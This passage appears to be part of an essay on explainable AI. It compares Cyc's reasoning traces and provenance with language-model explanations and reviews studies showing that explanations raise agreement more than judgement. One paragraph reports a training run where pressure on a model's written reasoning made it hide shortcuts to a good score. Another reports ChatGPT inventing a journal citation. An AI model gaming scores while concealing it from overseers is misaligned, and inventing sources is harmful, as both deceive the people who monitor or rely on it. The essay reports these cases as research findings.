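| Trace | Lists the steps, so that someone can check them | Shows which statements to check |
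| Proof checker | Tests every step automatically | No help |
| Provenance | No help | Shows whom to ask or what to read |
| Browsing | Little help, except with simple chains like Wikidata's | Turns up related statements, which may conflict |

The proof checker gives the most certain result, but it checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so it would accept Ana's proof. Provenance would be more useful to the officer, because it would show that the security desk wrote the training rule, and someone there could explain that the procedure for passes has changed. But an accurate record of who entered a statement and when does not show that the statement is true.

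The third question is about what people do with the answers, so none of the four tools can resolve it. A trace might help an officer notice the false rule, or it might make the conclusion look well supported. Finding out which happens more often requires watching people use such systems.

### A full line of reasoning, with sources

Lenat and Marcus argue that even a long argument can be trustworthy if its whole line of reasoning is available and every step has a documented source. By their standard, a user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get increasingly fundamental answers, down to first principles or accepted facts. They admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but point out that scientists expect it and that it matters in decisions about a family's health or money.

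A doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT named a real journal and real researchers, but the article did not exist. The doctor discovered this only because he tried to find it. Cyc, by contrast, stores each statement with its source, so it does not have to generate one afterwards.

This shows that someone can audit Cyc's arguments, but that isn't a reason to trust them unless somebody does audit them and would recognise a false statement. Lenat and Marcus list explanation as one of 16 capabilities for a trustworthy system, and don't claim that it is enough. The others include identifying the limits of its knowledge and revising old answers when new information arrives.

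They also warn that logic can lead to errors when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. Cyc's arguments, for example, can have a hundred steps. If those steps are independent and each is 99% reliable, all of them hold only about 37% of the time.

A careful reviewer can improve these odds, which supports Lenat and Marcus's case for a full trace. Suppose a reviewer compares every step with the facts of the case, never raises a false alarm, and notices nine out of ten failed steps. The probability that a step holds and passes review is 0.99, and the probability that it fails but passes anyway is 0.001. If all hundred steps pass, the chance that they all hold is (0.99/0.991)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With a reviewer who notices only half of the failed steps, it is about 60%. How much confidence the same trace justifies therefore depends heavily on how well its reviewer notices failed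 steps.

Lenat and Marcus suggest comparing a logical system with a language model as another check. They would be suspicious if Cyc deduced something that people have hardly ever written about, or if a language model asserted something that no logical argument supports. The comparison would probably not help with Ana, because "people who work in laboratories have had safety training" is the kind of sentence people write.

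A trace also differs from the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Cyc's reasoner records the statements it used, but a language model's reasoning is more generated text and may not match what the model did. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with taking shortcuts to a good score became 61% less frequent, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, how often the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

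### What physicians wanted and what auditors accepted

The early evidence concerns what people wanted from an expert system and what made them accept its advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

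Physicians surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe gave their highest score, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions. Being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. The physicians cared far less about a program never making an incorrect diagnosis, which scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that was as accurate as a human expert, provided that it could explain itself and was easy to work with.

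The survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, and opinions about the requirements hardly differed between groups of doctors. But all of them came from around one medical school or had chosen to take a course on the subject, and 46% had no experience with computers, so many were rating a feature they had never used. The survey could not show whether explanations would help them notice bad advice. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that explanations be understandable and persuasive, but persuasiveness helps only when the advice is right.

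In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations persuade users. Twenty practising auditors evaluated conclusions from a simulated expert system, which offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, the rationale behind a rule, and the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and the rationale changed their attitudes the most.

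This finding fits what Clancey and Swartout had found missing from MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor. But Ye and Johnson measured how acceptable the advice became, and they describe auditing as a field where nobody can readily verify whether a decision was correct. An auditor who accepts more advice may therefore be accepting more mistakes.

### More agreement, but little better judgement

Later experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

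| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without explanations or sources, participants found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones, because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is encouraging for systems that show the provenance of their answers.

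However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because those who clicked were more careful to begin with.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the model answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions gave readers the means to refute the answer, as Southwick hoped explanations would. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained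 one.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that people made slightly better decisions when an AI system's advice came with explanations. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. People rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40% without, but that difference could easily be chance.

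Decisions improved by about three percentage points because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right, not because they got better at detecting its mistakes. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, but none of the four groups averaged more than 67%.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two intermediate results, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. They had chosen the cars so that the final advice was equally reliable whether or not the two results agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to accept the advice, while disagreement did not change their decisions. A user reading a long trace could make the same mistake and accept its conclusion because many of the steps look right.

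Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed accuracy significantly. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the extra agreement in the explanation groups was with wrong predictions.

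Several other studies point the same way:

- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people new to AI who disagreed with the system and then read a text explanation switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations appeared, but accuracy did not improve.
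- *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that interfaces offering explanations improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, and that this partly accounted for their relying on it too much.
- *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 tests of advice with explanations. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the advice. Collecting the human and AI judgements independently, and then combining them, raised accuracy by three percentage points.

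According to Mishra and colleagues, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments also found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations gave no further benefit.

None of these recent experiments used a trace from a logical knowledge base, so their results may not fully apply to traces. A language model's explanation is an argument for its answer, and Kim and colleagues point out that it may not describe how the model reached that answer. A trace lists the statements that the answer depends on, and a user can look into each one. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on a system depends less on having an explanation than on being able to verify its claims. That would favour traces where the user knows the facts or can easily look them up. A newly hired safety officer may be unable to judge whether a statement such as "anyone who holds a pass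 has had safety training" is true.

### Engineers use explanations differently

A knowledge engineer can reasonably reply that these experiments test the wrong use of explanations. The participants had to decide whether to accept an answer, but an engineer usually asks for an explanation after finding that a conclusion is wrong. The explanation is unlikely to persuade the engineer to believe that conclusion, and its purpose is to reduce the number of statements that might be at fault. For the amputation error in SNOMED CT, it reduced that number from nearly 380,000 to six, which was useful however convincing the six statements were.

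This reply also suggests how explanations could make a system more trustworthy without helping anyone judge its answers better. Once an engineer corrects the rule about passes and safety training, the system stops drawing the false conclusion from it for any cleaner, and no safety officer has to notice the mistake. The experiments on reliance could not measure this benefit, because the system's accuracy stayed fixed throughout.

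But an engineer also has to decide which of the listed statements to believe, and can be too trusting. In the trials of ontology debugging, the students were more confident than their results justified. An engineer may also have no reason to ask for an explanation when a false conclusion looks plausible. Ana's supervisor knew she was untrained, but an engineer who saw the same mistake about a stranger in another building would have been in much the same position as the people judging used cars.

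The difference therefore depends more on what people already know than on their job titles. Explanations help most when someone has independent evidence that a conclusion is wrong, as the supervisor did. The reply is strong for debugging, but it gives little support to the claim that a trace lets an ordinary user judge whether an answer is safe to act on.

### Readable in parts and opaque as a whole

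Another objection is that someone with access to a knowledge base may be able to read any statement in it without understanding the whole. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more. Reading only ten billion of them, at one a second without a break, would take more than 300 years, so nobody can know in any detail everything that Cyc's statements imply.

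Cyc's builders could be wrong about how the system as a whole behaved. Although they could inspect its statements, traces and code, they took decades to notice that its general theorem prover was useless. That did no harm, but a false statement that is rarely used could go unnoticed just as long and then cause harm when someone relies on it.

A low error rate among the statements can also make the conclusions seem more reliable than they are. The sampled conclusions from SNOMED CT needed an average of about seven statements each. If 1% of statements were false and the errors were spread at random, about 7% of conclusions that need seven statements would depend on at least one false statement. Some of those conclusions would still be true, but a user could not tell which without checking.

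Testing a random sample of answers is a better way to estimate how often the system is wrong. If specialists check 300 answers to questions that users ask and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong. They don't need to see any reasoning, so the method works equally well for a language model. If they do find mistakes, those in a knowledge base are easier to correct, because an engineer can trace each one to particular statements.

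The objection therefore shows a limit of explanations but doesn't make them pointless. A user deciding how far to trust a system needs to know how often it answers similar questions correctly, and an explanation of a single answer can't show that.

### A readable vocabulary for learned models

Readable parts might be useful even if Cyc as a whole is too large to understand. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested paying Cycorp to release Cyc publicly so that researchers could use it to interpret learned models. Such models store what they have learned as enormous numbers of numerical values, which people can't read directly. Byrnes did not think that Cyc would lead to human-level AI. He wanted its vocabulary, and the proposal would work roughly like this:

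1. Researchers link patterns inside a learned model to terms in Cyc.
2. They use those links to test whether the model agrees with what Cyc holds, for example that air can pass through a screen door.
3. If the model disagrees with Cyc throughout some area, they re-examine the links there.

English would be a simpler vocabulary, but a single word may have dozens of meanings. Cyc has a separate term for each meaning, so a label would be less ambiguous. Cyc's millions of statements would also provide a large set of tests. Byrnes thought both vocabularies had strengths and researchers might want to use both.

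If a model failed to endorse one of Cyc's statements, the test could not show whether the link, the model or Cyc was wrong. Outsiders don't know how accurate Cyc is, so they would have trouble telling which. A learned model may also use concepts for which Cyc has no term.

Readers of the proposal doubted that Cyc was worth buying, because researchers could already extract common-sense knowledge from language models. Byrnes welcomed readable knowledge bases however people made them, but wondered how an automatic method would produce clear labels without someone writing them. In January 2026 he marked the proposal as badly out of date in several respects and referred readers to his revised discussion in his series on brain-like AI safety.
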